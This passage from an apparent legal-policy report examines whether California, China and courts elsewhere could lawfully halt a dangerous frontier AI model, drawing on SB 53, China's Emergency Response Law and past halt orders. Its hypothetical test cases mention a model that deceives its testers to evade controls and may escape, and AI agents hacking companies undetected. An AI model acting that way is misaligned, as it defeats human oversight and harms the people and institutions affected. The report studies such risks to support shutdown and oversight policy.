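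Withdrawing the model would cut off customers in the other 49 states, and some would complain that California was governing them. But the governor has a good reason for the wider order, because blocking only Californian users would achieve little. An attacker in Ohio could still use the model to break into a hospital in Fresno. The governor has no power over the foreign site. A state has no equivalent of the sanctions a president could threaten, and a 12-hour deadline leaves little time to ask Washington for them.

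With more time, California could cooperate with other states, since the Act lets the governor make mutual aid plans and other arrangements with them to protect life and property. An agreement with Texas on who would enter which data centre, and whose evidence they would act on, would fill much of the gap shown in the table. However, states that compete for data centres might be reluctant to sign one.

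### Conflict with federal law

Valid federal law overrides state law, but the president's opposition to state AI rules does not do so by itself. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a federal policy that treats burdensome regulation as an obstacle to winning the AI race with China, set out partly in a December 2025 executive order and March 2026 recommendations to Congress. An executive order cannot repeal a California statute, and the recommendations have no legal force until Congress acts on them.

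Congress could remove a state shutdown power, and OpenAI has proposed something close to that in its June 2026 plan for "reverse federalism". *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, summarises the plan. Congress would write recent and pending state AI laws, including California's, into federal law and then stop the states from making their own. California's reporting rules would continue as federal law, but a new state power to shut models down might not survive.

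A federal ban on state AI regulation might well block a dedicated AI law but not the Emergency Services Act, a 1970 statute that applies to floods and riots. A developer ordered to halt would argue that the order is AI regulation whatever statute the governor cites, and the outcome would depend on how Congress had worded the ban.

The governor's order could also conflict directly with federal work. If the Pentagon were using the model, or a federal agency had bought the data centre's capacity under the Defense Production Act, the governor could not lawfully stop that work, so his order would need an exception for it. In the training case, that exception might give a determined developer, or a president who disagreed with the governor, an easy way to keep the chips running.

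Rubenstein (2026) argues in *The Myth of Inevitability* that states have a political opening, and perhaps a moral duty, to protect their citizens unless Congress acts. This is a good argument for passing state laws before Congress acts, but it would not protect those laws if Congress decided to override them.

### What SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services

A governor can only use emergency powers if somebody tells him about the danger. California's main frontier AI law, SB 53, is mostly about that. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, the enactment date given in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), and it took effect in 2026. Large frontier developers must publish their safety frameworks and assess catastrophic risks. The law gives the state's Office of Emergency Services two streams of information:

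- reports of "critical safety incidents", from developers or members of the public;
- confidential summaries of developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally.

The internal-use summaries matter for the training case because a company may use a model for its own research long before offering it to customers. The law also protects certain whistleblowers, who might include the employee who passed on the test results.

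Under SB 53, a developer normally has 15 days to report an incident, which is too slow for both test cases. If there is an imminent threat, it must tell law enforcement within 24 hours, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). That is within the 48 hours available in the training case but twice the 12 hours available in the deployment case. The training case might not count as an incident, because SB 53 covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, but not if the deception happens in a test designed to elicit it.

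SB 53 does not give the Office of Emergency Services the power to stop a model, or require developers to be able to stop one. A 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to build in a way to shut their models down. Newsom vetoed it, while agreeing that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee pointed out in July 2025 that SB 53 left the shutdown requirement out.

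Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, calls SB 53 "woefully inadequate" as a model for federal law, partly because it lacks "any emergency response mechanism." The group notes that SB 53 does not require a developer that finds a catastrophic risk in a deployed system to reduce it. Wasil and colleagues had warned about this gap in 2024.

The criticism is stronger for a federal version than for California. A federal copy of SB 53 would come with no general power to act on the reports, because the Stafford Act gives the president no authority over companies. In California, the office that receives the reports also prepares the state for emergencies, and it works for a governor who can issue orders with the force of law. An official could use SB 53 and the Emergency Services Act together, although they were not designed for that.

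### The September order and the November recommendations

Newsom returned to the shutdown idea after the summer's AI break-ins. On 18 September 2026 he signed an order that mentioned AI agents hacking other companies, "in some instances undetected for months". The order gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to state law, in consultation with the Office of Emergency Services and national experts. Newsom did not proclaim an emergency or require anyone to stop anything.

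The agency had to consider at least four changes. Independent verifiers would work inside frontier laboratories and check the safety documents that developers already file. Frontier models would need a "kill switch", which a verifier would test continually. Developers would have to report a range of loss-of-control incidents, including the kind that had recently occurred. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, noted that some of these changes came from the bill Newsom had vetoed, and that he had suggested a special legislative session to deal with the issue.

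In September, the proposal called for companies to build a shutdown switch. Under the recommendations released on 18 November, the state could also "order an immediate shutdown in an emergency", and developers would have to create verified "risk-containment protocols" for shutting down their models, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

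The governor's announcement calls this authority "new" and does not present it as a repair to the Emergency Services Act. It cites no court ruling, missing word or failed order that makes the Act inadequate. Instead, it criticizes federal inaction and companies that police themselves. The Office of Emergency Services took part in the consultation, so the agency had access to people who know the existing law well. The announcement is therefore not official confirmation that California's governor has no power to halt a model today.

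There are still good reasons to want the new power. The state can use the existing Act to make a company stop, but once an emergency has begun, the Act cannot give the company a tested way of stopping. A dedicated law could also set a serious fine and remove the argument about whether responding to a training run requires the combined forces of several counties. The announcement does not settle who would sign a shutdown order, what would count as an emergency or how a company could appeal, and those details would determine whether the new power was easier to use than the existing one.

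Two other recommendations could matter more in the training case. One would require independent testing during training as well as deployment, so officials would not have to depend on a leak. The other would let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. If the developer's plan to let its model run its own research exceeded the cap, the state could forbid it in advance without proving an emergency.

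### Reactions and the next governor

The published reactions were favorable. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the report "excellent" and praised its detailed guidance on emergency shutdown authorities. AVERI, a nonprofit focused on outside audits of frontier AI, urged Newsom to call a special session or use his existing authority. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project also wanted immediate action. These comments come from Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), which drew on the governor's own press releases, so the lack of objections is unsurprising, and developers who would have to obey a shutdown order may be less supportive.

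Newsom leaves office in January 2027. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation and said that AI companies "do not get to grade their own safety". Becerra also knows the Emergency Services Act, because as California's attorney general he was among the lawyers who represented Newsom in the postal-ballot case.

How soon the state could use a new power depends partly on the type of bill that creates it. An ordinary bill that Becerra signed in 2027 would normally take effect on 1 January 2028. A bill passed in a special session would take effect about three months after the session ended. An urgency bill could take effect immediately but would need a two-thirds vote in both houses.

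## China's choice to place AI incidents inside its general emergency system

Chinese officials would handle an AI crisis through the same system they use for floods, factory explosions and epidemics, whereas campaigners in Britain and the United States want a dedicated AI emergency power. The legal basis is the *Emergency Response Law* (2024), passed by the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), China's parliament. The committee revised the original 2007 law because COVID-19 had exposed "gaps, weaknesses, and shortcomings" in public-health legislation, according to NPC Observer's *Post-Covid Revisions to China's Emergency Response and Border Health Laws* (2024). The revised law mentions AI only once, as a technology that can help emergency responders.

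### How the national plan classifies AI

The law covers sudden events that cause or may cause serious harm to society and call for emergency measures. An event must also be a natural disaster, an accident, a public health incident or a public security incident. The National Emergency Response Plan, which Xinhua published in February 2025, sorts particular dangers into these four classes. Cyber-security and data-security incidents count as accidents, along with fires and nuclear accidents, while crimes and terrorism count as public security incidents.

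None of the four classes mentions AI. "AI security" appears later in the plan, in a long list of things officials should monitor, alongside earthquakes, infectious diseases and unusual financial activity. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) cites this list as evidence that China classifies AI security incidents alongside natural disasters. This goes slightly further than the plan, which requires officials to watch for AI dangers but doesn't give AI incidents a class of their own. An actual incident would have to count as a cyber-security incident, a crime or something similar, which would rarely be difficult because the lists of incidents in the four classes are open-ended.

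The classification matters mainly because it decides who is in charge. The office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which also regulates the internet as the Cyberspace Administration of China, coordinates the response to cyber incidents, while the Ministry of Public Security does so for major public security incidents. Both could claim the lead in the deployment case, where nobody may know at first whether a person is directing the attack.

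Under the plan, officials should also respond at a higher level than usual to events that are unlikely but very dangerous. This instruction suits AI well, because experts may disagree about how likely a catastrophe is.

### What officials can order a company to do

After an accident, Article 73 of the law lets the government in charge ban or restrict the use of equipment and facilities, and suspend business activities that might make the harm worse. This wording can be applied to a data centre fairly easily. In a public security incident, Article 74 lets officials control buildings, equipment and the electricity supply in a particular area. In either case they can demand information from companies and requisition property, for which they must pay fair compensation.

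Any government at county level or above can use these powers without a vote. It must send its orders to the standing committee of the local people's congress, but only for the record. The law sets no fixed time limit, although the measures must end once the danger is under control. The measures must also be proportionate, and officials must choose the available option that does the least damage to people's rights.

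The fines are small. A company that ignores a known hazard and so causes a fairly serious emergency can be fined at most 1 million yuan, or about $140,000. Wei (2024) compared the drafts of the law and found that 1 million yuan was the minimum in the first draft. The same article of the law lets officials close the business or revoke its licences, which a large developer would fear much more. Under the NPC Standing Committee's final text, officials must first tell a company that merely disobeys an order to comply, and the company faces administrative penalties only if serious consequences follow. Other laws may make the disobedience a crime.

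### The September 2025 guide

The most detailed document on AI emergencies comes from TC260, the committee that writes China's cyber-security standards. Its guide for generative AI services, dated 15 September 2025, divides the work into preparation, monitoring and early warning, response, and review. According to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security* (2025), companies should write a plan for each type and level of incident, set up a response team, train staff and hold drills. They should report incidents at Level 3 or above immediately and lesser ones in routine reports.

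The guide has four severity levels and ten incident categories, including data leaks, cyber-attacks and breaches of content rules. The grading criteria include the importance of the affected services and data and the seriousness of business losses, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025). A model in training has no users and has caused no business losses, so it would probably get a low grade on both criteria.

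One reason for the poor fit is that TC260 took the categories from a general standard for cyber-security incidents, as LexisNexis' *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025) notes. Another is the government's interest in what chatbots say. The guide's recommended measures include keyword libraries, and Trivium China's *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025) treats the guide mainly as a tool for controlling content, although the guide also covers cyber-attacks.

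The guide is not law. A later draft in the same series, TC260's *Cybersecurity Standards Practice Guide* (2026), describes these guides as technical documents that publicise standards and give practical advice. It advises organisations that use AI to plan for emergency shutdown and for taking control from the system with a single command. British MPs wanted to place a similar but binding duty on data centres.

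| Document | Legal status | Use for a halt order |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency Response Law (revised 2024) | Binding law | Can stop equipment and business activity once an emergency exists |
| National Emergency Response Plan (2025) | Instructions to officials | None on its own; officials need a power from a law |
| Interim Measures on generative AI (2023) | Binding regulation | Can suspend a public service; does not cover unreleased research |
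| Basic security standard for generative AI (2025) | Recommended standard | None, but affects whether a model can be released |
| Emergency guide for generative AI (2025) | Voluntary guidance | None; helps companies prepare |

The line between binding and voluntary is less sharp in practice than in the table. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* reports that the cyberspace regulator has issued few new binding AI rules recently and instead keeps its influence through TC260's documents. A company that needs the regulator's approval for its next model has a good reason to follow those documents. But CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, a translation of the basic security standard, comes with a warning that the standard's stricter measures may be hard to enforce while Chinese developers are competing fiercely.

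### What the system lacks for catastrophic risks

Zhang and colleagues, who presented their paper at the FAccT conference in June 2026, think the general system is a good foundation. It has clear phases and an established chain of command, and officials have used it in many disasters. But they criticize China for doing too little about AI in the phases before an emergency begins. They compare the measures they want to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes.

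Developers must already assess a public model before release. The basic security standard covers 31 risks in areas such as forbidden content, discrimination, unfair competition and reliability. Zhang and colleagues want developers to also test for capabilities that could lead to catastrophe, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping human control. An early draft from February 2024 did mention models that copy themselves, write malware or help make such weapons.

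Their main proposal is to require each leading developer to have a frontier safety policy, which is a written commitment to apply certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain dangerous capability. The regulator would register a new model only if the developer had such a policy and the model had passed tests for dangerous capabilities. The policy would have to include thresholds that the current model has not reached, so that the developer plans its response before needing it.

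The case for making this compulsory is fairly strong. Three Chinese companies promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks, but none had done so when the paper was written. American experience also supports the case, since in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its own commitment to pause development.

Zhang and colleagues accept that such policies work best against anticipated dangers, and only if the tests are good and companies are honest. Timing is a more serious problem for the training case, because registration comes before public release, and the developer in that case wants to use its model for its own research and may never register it. Zhang and colleagues support testing throughout development and suggest that a future AI law could require safety policies, which would be a better basis for earlier checks. They say much less about who would order a developer to stop.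 Their list of responses includes suspending internal access to a critically dangerous model, but they leave most of the action to developers and the companies that supply their computing power.

It is unclear how urgent Chinese officials consider the problem. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) interpret TC260's latest safety framework as showing growing concern about loss of control. But CAICT, a government-affiliated research institute, rated loss of control "medium-low priority" because it seemed unlikely in the near term, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. Xinhua's *China issues plan to advance emergency response system modernization during 2026-2030* (2026) reports that the government's plan concentrates on workplace safety and disasters.

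### The two test cases in China

In the training case, the regulator cannot use its most familiar tool, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, because they apply only to services offered to the public in China and expressly exclude research that a company keeps to itself.

The Emergency Response Law does not clearly allow officials to shut down a data centre before an AI accident. Article 73 applies after an accident has happened. Officials could argue that this condition is met before any harm occurs, because the law's definition of an emergency includes sudden events that "may" cause serious harm. A British minister would need much the same argument under the Civil Contingencies Act. China's law also has a warning stage for emergencies that are about to happen, but the closures it lists are of places that the danger might hit, and the data centre would be the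 source of the danger. The national plan includes halting work and production at the warning stage, but only "in accordance with the law", so it does not supply the missing power.

Two other powers may fit better. Article 33 requires local governments to inspect hazards that could easily cause an accident and to order companies to take precautions, which might include a pause. China's Work Safety Law goes further by letting inspectors who find a major accident hazard order a company to stop using equipment. If the company refuses and there is a real danger of an accident, inspectors can have its electricity cut off, with 24 hours' notice except in an emergency. Applying a law about mines and factories to an AI model would be new, as it would be with the similar British law, but the procedure fits within 48 hours.

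A Chinese developer would very probably halt training or deployment anyway, because few companies there would refuse a direct request from the central government, whichever legal provision an official cited.

In the deployment case, hospitals are failing, so the trigger is easy to meet. If the attack is an accident, officials can stop the machines and the business activity under Article 73. If it is a crime or terrorism, they can control the equipment and its power supply under Article 74. They could therefore act at both Chinese sites before deciding what kind of event it was. Since November 2025, separate binding rules have required operators to report fairly serious cyber incidents within four hours, or one hour for critical infrastructure, so officials should learn of the attack early enough to use most of the 12 hours.

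Foreign sites remain a problem because, for emergencies abroad, the law only tells the foreign ministry and other departments to manage the response. China already filters its international connections, so it can block foreign traffic more thoroughly than Britain can, but it cannot switch off the machines. It also could not recall a model whose weights were public, and several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights.

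### Where the speed comes from

China did not rely on emergency law for its best-known fast interventions against technology companies. On 2 July 2021, two days after the ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York, the cyberspace regulator opened a security review of Didi and stopped the company from registering new users. On 4 July, the regulator ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. The regulator used security and data laws that apply at any time.

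Something similar happened in early 2026 with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that spread quickly through Chinese companies and local governments. Zhang and colleagues report that regulators soon restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies, while technical bodies warned that the agent might delete emails and important data. The government could act quickly partly because it was restricting its own offices and companies it owned, so the case is weak evidence of how fast it could stop a private developer.

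Even during COVID-19, Chinese local governments relied mainly on the infectious-disease law. Cao, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences, recalls that officials were at first unsure whether to use that law or the Emergency Response Law. British ministers also chose a public health law over their general emergency statute in 2020. Although China has formally placed AI incidents in its general emergency system, its officials seem to prefer a specific law when they have one.

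The Emergency Response Law also lets one command body direct several agencies, and it covers electricity and equipment as well as online services. China's Administrative Coercion Law normally requires officials to explain a measure such as sealing a company's equipment and to hear the company's response, but it leaves emergency measures to other laws. The Emergency Response Law does not require a hearing first.

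Weak court review is another explanation, though the written rules are less unusual than one might expect. Chinese companies can sue government agencies. An order normally stays in force during the case, as British emergency regulations do, but a judge can suspend it if enforcing it would cause irreparable loss and suspending it would not harm the public interest. Some decisions cannot be challenged, including the declaration of a state of emergency and the outcome of a data security review.

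The larger difference is that the Communist Party leads the courts as well as the government, so a company that sued over a national security order could expect to lose and to damage its relations with its regulator. Didi did not sue, and when the regulator fined it about 8 billion yuan in 2022, it publicly accepted the penalty.

Weak courts probably do more to explain why Chinese orders last than why they take effect quickly. The American export-control letter took Anthropic's models offline within hours, even though companies in the United States often sue the government. Didi's case moved fast mostly because the regulator already had powers over the online service and the company needed the regulator's goodwill. In the training case the government would lack those powers over services, so it would depend much more on the developer's fear of refusing.

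### What other countries could copy

The parts of China's system that other countries could best adopt are those that apply before an emergency begins. Britain or an American state could require frontier developers to register their models, name a contact whom officials can reach at any hour, grade incidents on a common scale, report the worst within hours and take part in drills. Ordinary legislation could impose all of these duties, and courts could review them in the usual way. The duties would help most in the deployment case, because officials would already know whom to call.

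A country could also copy Article 73's express power to stop equipment and business activity. But Chinese officials can rely on broad categories because they rarely have to defend them against a determined opponent. In Britain or the United States, the developer's lawyers would immediately question whether an "accident" had happened at a data centre where nobody was hurt. Legislators there would need to specify that a dangerous test result, together with a refusal to pause, is enough to trigger the power.

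A country that copied China's weak courts would find it harder to correct a mistaken order. Anthropic could publish its evidence against the June letter, and a customer could sue over the letter. A Chinese developer with equally good evidence would have fewer ways to make officials respond to it.

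## What courts have done when governments halted private activity

If weak courts help Chinese orders last, strong courts might make halt orders unworkable elsewhere. Critics say orders under general emergency statutes are especially easy to challenge. Three past halts offer a test of these claims: the American ban on deepwater oil drilling in 2010, the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, and Canada's freezing of protesters' bank accounts in 2022. Only the Canadian government used a general emergency statute. American officials used laws that Congress had written for drilling and aviation, so those two cases suggest how a dedicated AI emergency power might hold up in court.

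| | Drilling ban | Canadian emergency | 737 MAX grounding in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government acts | 28 May 2010 | 14 February 2022 | 13 March 2019 |
| Opponents go to court | Day 10 | Day 4 | Boeing never did |
| First ruling on suspending the measures | Day 25: judge blocks the ban | Day 15: judge dismisses the request, as the measures have ended | None |
| Halt ends | Day 137, after a 20-day gap | Day 9 | Day 616 |
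| Latest major ruling | Day 914, on contempt of court | Day 1,432, against the government; a further appeal is pending | None |

### The drilling ban

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded on 20 April 2010, killing 11 workers and starting a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. On 28 May, with oil still flowing, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar suspended the drilling of new deepwater wells for six months. His order covered 33 wells that already had permits. The Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act gives the government broad power to order such suspensions when there is a threat of "serious, irreparable, or immediate harm".

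Hornbeck Offshore Services, which ran supply ships for the oil industry, sued on 7 June. Judge Martin Feldman, who sat on the federal trial court for eastern Louisiana, blocked the drilling ban on 22 June, a day after the hearing, in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (2010). Hornbeck and the companies that joined its suit owned ships and shipyards but did not drill wells. In an AI case, a supplier or customer might therefore sue even if the cloud provider obeyed the order.

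American judges cannot replace an agency's judgement with their own, but the agency must show a rational connection between the facts it found and the action it took. Feldman found that Salazar's evidence concerned one rig, but his order covered all of them. The report behind the ban did not analyse the danger at the other 33 wells, although most of the rigs there had passed an inspection since the explosion. The report discussed drilling below 1,000 feet, but the ban applied from 500 feet. Feldman also saw no sign that Salazar had considered a narrower option, such as suspending individual rigs until they met the new safety rules.

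The report had also misled readers by saying that seven engineers had peer-reviewed its recommendations, when the draft they saw had a narrower ban. Five of them and three other experts publicly disagreed with the blanket ban. A developer could make the same argument if officials overstated how far experts agreed about a dangerous AI model.

The Center for Progressive Reform's *Judge’s Injunction Blocking Moratorium on Deepwater Drilling Discounts Statutory Intent* (2010) argued that Feldman had ignored both the emergency and Congress's clear intent to let officials suspend dangerous drilling. This criticism seems partly right. Feldman raised good objections to the evidence, but he wrote much more about lost contracts and jobs than about what a second blowout might do while the first was still using up the government's resources.

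Salazar lost in court, but drilling barely resumed. He announced within hours that he would issue a new ban, and the rig operators waited for it. On 8 July an appeals court refused his request to suspend Feldman's ruling, partly because he had not shown that anyone was likely to resume drilling while the appeal was pending.

On 12 July Salazar replaced the first ban with a second, which had a much longer explanation and depended on the type of safety equipment instead of the depth of the water. He lifted it on 12 October. In February 2011 Feldman held the Interior Department in contempt of court for imposing the second ban, in a ruling summarised by the environmental law journal ELR. An appeals court reversed him by two votes to one in November 2012. The injunction from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana had barred officials from enforcing the 28 May order and the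 notice implementing it, but not from issuing a new order, even one with much the same effect.

A government that loses its first case can therefore sometimes try again with better reasons, as Salazar did 20 days later. In the training case, the developer would have passed its 48-hour deadline long before then, unless it was as cautious as the rig operators.

### Canada's frozen accounts

In early 2022, truck drivers and others protesting COVID-19 rules blocked central Ottawa for more than two weeks and closed several border crossings. The Canadian government declared a public order emergency on 14 February. The next day it ordered banks and other financial companies to freeze the accounts of anyone taking part in the prohibited protests.

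The companies had to work out which of their customers the order covered, and the police helped by giving them information on about 57 people and organisations. The companies froze about 257 accounts, according to the Federal Court of Appeal's *Attorney General of Canada v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026). No judge approved the freezes first. The government did not need the protesters to cooperate, because the banks controlled the accounts and the order protected them from being sued for obeying it. A cloud provider would be in a similar position if a government ordered it to switch off a developer's chips.

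On 18 February, a nurses' group and one of its directors asked Canada's Federal Court to suspend the emergency measures. Judge Richard Mosley set a hearing for 25 February, but the government ended the emergency on 23 February. He dismissed the request in *Canadian Frontline Nurses v. Attorney General of Canada* (2022) because there was nothing left to suspend.

Mosley added that the request would probably have failed anyway. Applicants for a suspension must raise a serious legal question and show that they will suffer irreparable harm and that refusing the suspension would do more harm than granting it. These applicants would also have had to show that they were likely to win the full case, because a suspension would have given them everything they wanted. They had no evidence that their own accounts had been frozen. Canadian judges presume at this stage that properly enacted measures serve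 the public. An AI developer could give much better evidence of harm, since it would know exactly which training run it had lost, but it would still have to overcome that presumption.

In January 2024 Mosley ruled that the emergency declaration had been unlawful. By then he had a much fuller record, including cabinet papers and testimony from a public inquiry. The government had asked him to dismiss the case because the measures were long over, but he thought leaving the law uncertain would harm society. The Federal Court of Appeal unanimously upheld his ruling on 16 January 2026.

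### What the Canadian judges wanted to see

The appeal judges said that ministers have wide discretion over whether to use emergency powers once the legal conditions are met, but that judges check those conditions much more strictly. Parliament had deliberately changed the draft law to require "reasonable grounds" rather than only the government's "opinion". The judges took this to mean that ministers needed "compelling and credible information" of a threat to Canada's security, as the law defines it.

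The government's own records weakened its case most. Canada's security service had concluded that the protests were not such a threat. An official asked for a second assessment on 14 February, but ministers declared the emergency before anyone had written it. A memorandum to the prime minister warned that its conclusion "may be vulnerable to challenge" and said that a more detailed assessment would follow separately, but nobody produced one.

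Ministers also had to show that existing laws could not deal with the situation. The head of the federal police thought that officers had not yet used all their powers. Police had cleared the Ambassador Bridge, the country's busiest border crossing, two days after a judge granted an injunction against the protesters on 11 February. Most provinces said they could cope, and the government did not address this in its written reasons. In court, its lawyers explained why the army would have been a poor alternative, but the judges refused to accept reasons that were missing from the original documents.

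The government says this was unfair and accuses the judges of "second-guessing with the benefit of 20/20 hindsight", in a submission described in The Canadian Press' *Lower courts' reasoning 'neuters' Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court* (2026). In its favour, the public inquiry concluded in February 2023 that ministers had met the legal threshold, and Mosley admitted that he might have agreed with them at the time. But the security service's assessment, the police chief's view and the provinces' objections all came before the declaration. The hindsight argument is more persuasive about the border crossing at Coutts, Alberta, where police had just seized weapons and ministers could not be sure that the danger was over.

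The Supreme Court of Canada agreed on 22 October 2026 to hear the government's appeal, according to its docket for *Attorney General of Canada v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026). It had not set a hearing date by the end of that month. Deadlines for written arguments run into May 2027, so the final ruling will come more than five years after the nine-day emergency.

Courts elsewhere may be more lenient towards governments. Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026) notes that judges in common-law countries have usually deferred to governments that declare emergencies. Lawfare treats the Canadian ruling as an exception to a trend towards routine emergency rule across the Americas.

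### How the Canadian ruling would apply to AI

The deployment case might fail under the part of the law that Canada used in 2022. The appeal judges accepted that damaging infrastructure could count as serious violence against property if it cuts off the energy that heats homes. But the relevant definition also requires a political, religious or ideological aim, which a criminal gang might not have and an AI agent acting alone seems unlikely to have. If there were evidence of sabotage or a foreign state's involvement, the case could fit other parts of the definition.

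A public welfare emergency, which covers a "real or imminent" accident, might fit both test cases better. In the training case, the government could argue that the model's escape was imminent and would be an accident. It would also have to show that no other federal law could deal with the danger. This might be easier than in 2022, because few laws deal with a dangerous training run, whereas police had many laws to use against people blocking roads.

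The appeal judges also held that freezing an account was not in itself a "seizure" under the Canadian Charter, because the Charter's protection against seizure covers privacy, not property. However, forcing banks to give police customers' financial information without proper safeguards did breach the Charter. An order to switch off chips would therefore raise fewer privacy problems than an order to hand over logs that identify a model's users.

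### The grounding of the 737 MAX

The aviation case began when a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, sent pilots new instructions but let the aircraft keep flying. In December its staff estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people.

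China and Indonesia grounded their MAX aircraft on 11 March. That day the FAA told airlines that the MAX was still safe to fly. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union grounded it on 12 March. Canada followed on 13 March, and a few hours later the FAA issued its own emergency order, saying that satellite data and wreckage had revealed similarities between the two crashes. The FAA had the legal power to ground the aircraft throughout the 135 days between the first crash and its order, but used it only when its view of the evidence changed.

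When the FAA's head is "of the opinion" that there is an aviation safety emergency, the agency can issue an order immediately, without notice or the usual procedures. Canada's Parliament rejected similar wording for its emergency law. A company can challenge an FAA order in a federal appeals court, which can suspend the order for good cause.

Boeing never challenged the 20-month grounding in court. By the time the FAA acted, most of the world had grounded the aircraft, passengers were afraid of it, and Boeing itself publicly supported the order, so a lawsuit would have made little commercial sense. The lack of a challenge from Boeing is therefore weak evidence that the order would have survived one. The developer in the training case has much more reason to sue, because it thinks it can win a race by continuing to train.

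The FAA let the MAX return on 18 November 2020, under published conditions. Boeing had to change the automatic system that had pushed the aircraft's nose down. The new version compared two sensors instead of relying on one, and it could no longer repeatedly overpower the pilots. Airlines had to move some wiring, test the sensors and test-fly each aircraft, and pilots had to train in a simulator. The FAA had invited public comments on the main changes in August. Other regulators did their own reviews. Europe allowed flights again in January 2021, and Chinese airlines did not resume them until January 2023.

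Perez points out that laws on stopping AI almost entirely omit the conditions for restarting. Such conditions could also help a government in court. Feldman criticized the drilling report partly because it did not explain how long the safety improvements would take. An order that specified which tests a model must pass, and who would run them, would be easier to defend than one that simply lasted six months.

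### One model or a whole industry

Feldman asked in his ruling, "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" A lawyer quoted in Earthjustice's *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf* replied, in effect, that a government would reasonably ground every 747 if one crashed because of a fault. The MAX case suggests that both were partly right. Regulators grounded every MAX because they all shared a suspect design, but let Boeing's other models fly. Drilling rigs had different designs, equipment and operators, so a problem with one was weaker evidence of a problem with the others.

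Copies of an AI model are even more alike than aircraft because they have the same weights, so if one copy deceives its testers, officials have good reason to worry about the others. An order against a named model would therefore resemble the MAX grounding, while a ban on all frontier training would be closer to the drilling ban. The licensee's modified copy in the deployment case falls between the two, and officials would need evidence that the modification had not removed the danger.

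### Whether a court can act in time

Judges can most easily stop a halt before it begins when the government announces it in advance, as it did with the TikTok and WeChat bans. An order that takes effect immediately may end before a judge is ready to rule, as Canada's did. The drilling ban was due to last six months, which gave Judge Feldman plenty of time. But a court may act before even a brief order ends, since opponents of California's postal-ballot order won a temporary restraining order in a day.

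When a halt lasts only days, the government's main legal risk is having to defend it at an early hearing with little evidence ready. The company may find that an unlawful order ends before a court can overturn it. A ruling years later may help the company claim damages or deter the next government, but it cannot restore a lost lead over a competitor.

Once a halt lasts months, losses mount and judges can reasonably expect officials to have investigated. Officials would also find it harder to explain why they had not tried something narrower, such as letting training continue under independent supervision. A sensible government would start with a short order against one model and prepare a second order with fuller evidence before the first expired, whereas Salazar issued a second order only because he lost in court.

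In the training case, the first order should at least include the test results, an honest account of any disagreement among experts, and an explanation of why a milder measure would not work. Officials could probably assemble these in 48 hours. In the deployment case, they might have to sign the order within 12 hours on thinner evidence, though the hospital failures would strengthen their case.

### Whether companies obey or wait

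A developer might prefer to keep training and challenge the order later. If a government prosecutes a company for disobeying an official's order, the company can usually argue that the order was unlawful. It generally can't use that defence if it disobeys a court order, which it must obey until a court lifts it, even if the judge was wrong. This is another reason a court order is a stronger threat than the penalties in most emergency laws. But a government that seeks one on the first day must show its evidence sooner, and if the court refuses, the developer's position will be stronger.

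A developer whose cloud provider has already obeyed the order cannot take this risk. It would have to persuade a judge to have the chips switched back on. If officials had promised another order, the provider might still hesitate, as the rig operators in the Gulf did.

### Whether a dedicated power is safer from challenge

The drilling case suggests that an order issued under a dedicated AI emergency power could still fail in court. Congress had clearly given officials power to suspend drilling, so Feldman did not have to decide whether an old law covered a new activity, a question central to the TikTok and tariff cases. Salazar still lost because his evidence was too weak and his order too broad. Canada's government also lost in the later rulings on its use of a general emergency power, but no court suspended that power while it was in use.

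Aviation law has advantages that a new AI statute would not have at first. The FAA had certified the MAX, knew every American airline that flew it, and could draw on a long tradition of crash investigation. It can also act before anyone dies, as it did in January 2013 when it grounded Boeing's 787 after two battery failures. That grounding is the closest aviation parallel to halting AI training, but the FAA had a burnt battery as physical evidence, while an AI regulator might have only test results that experts interpret differently.

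A dedicated AI law would settle whether officials may halt a model, but they would still have to justify each order. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, would allow only proportionate action. A developer could cite that limit to argue, much as Hornbeck did, that the evidence supported only a narrower order.

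## Whether the missing element is legal power or technical ability

A well-justified halt order achieves little if nobody can switch the system off or if copies keep running elsewhere. Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, has tried to measure how often the obstacle to stopping AI is legal and how often technical.

### How often anybody stopped a harmful AI system

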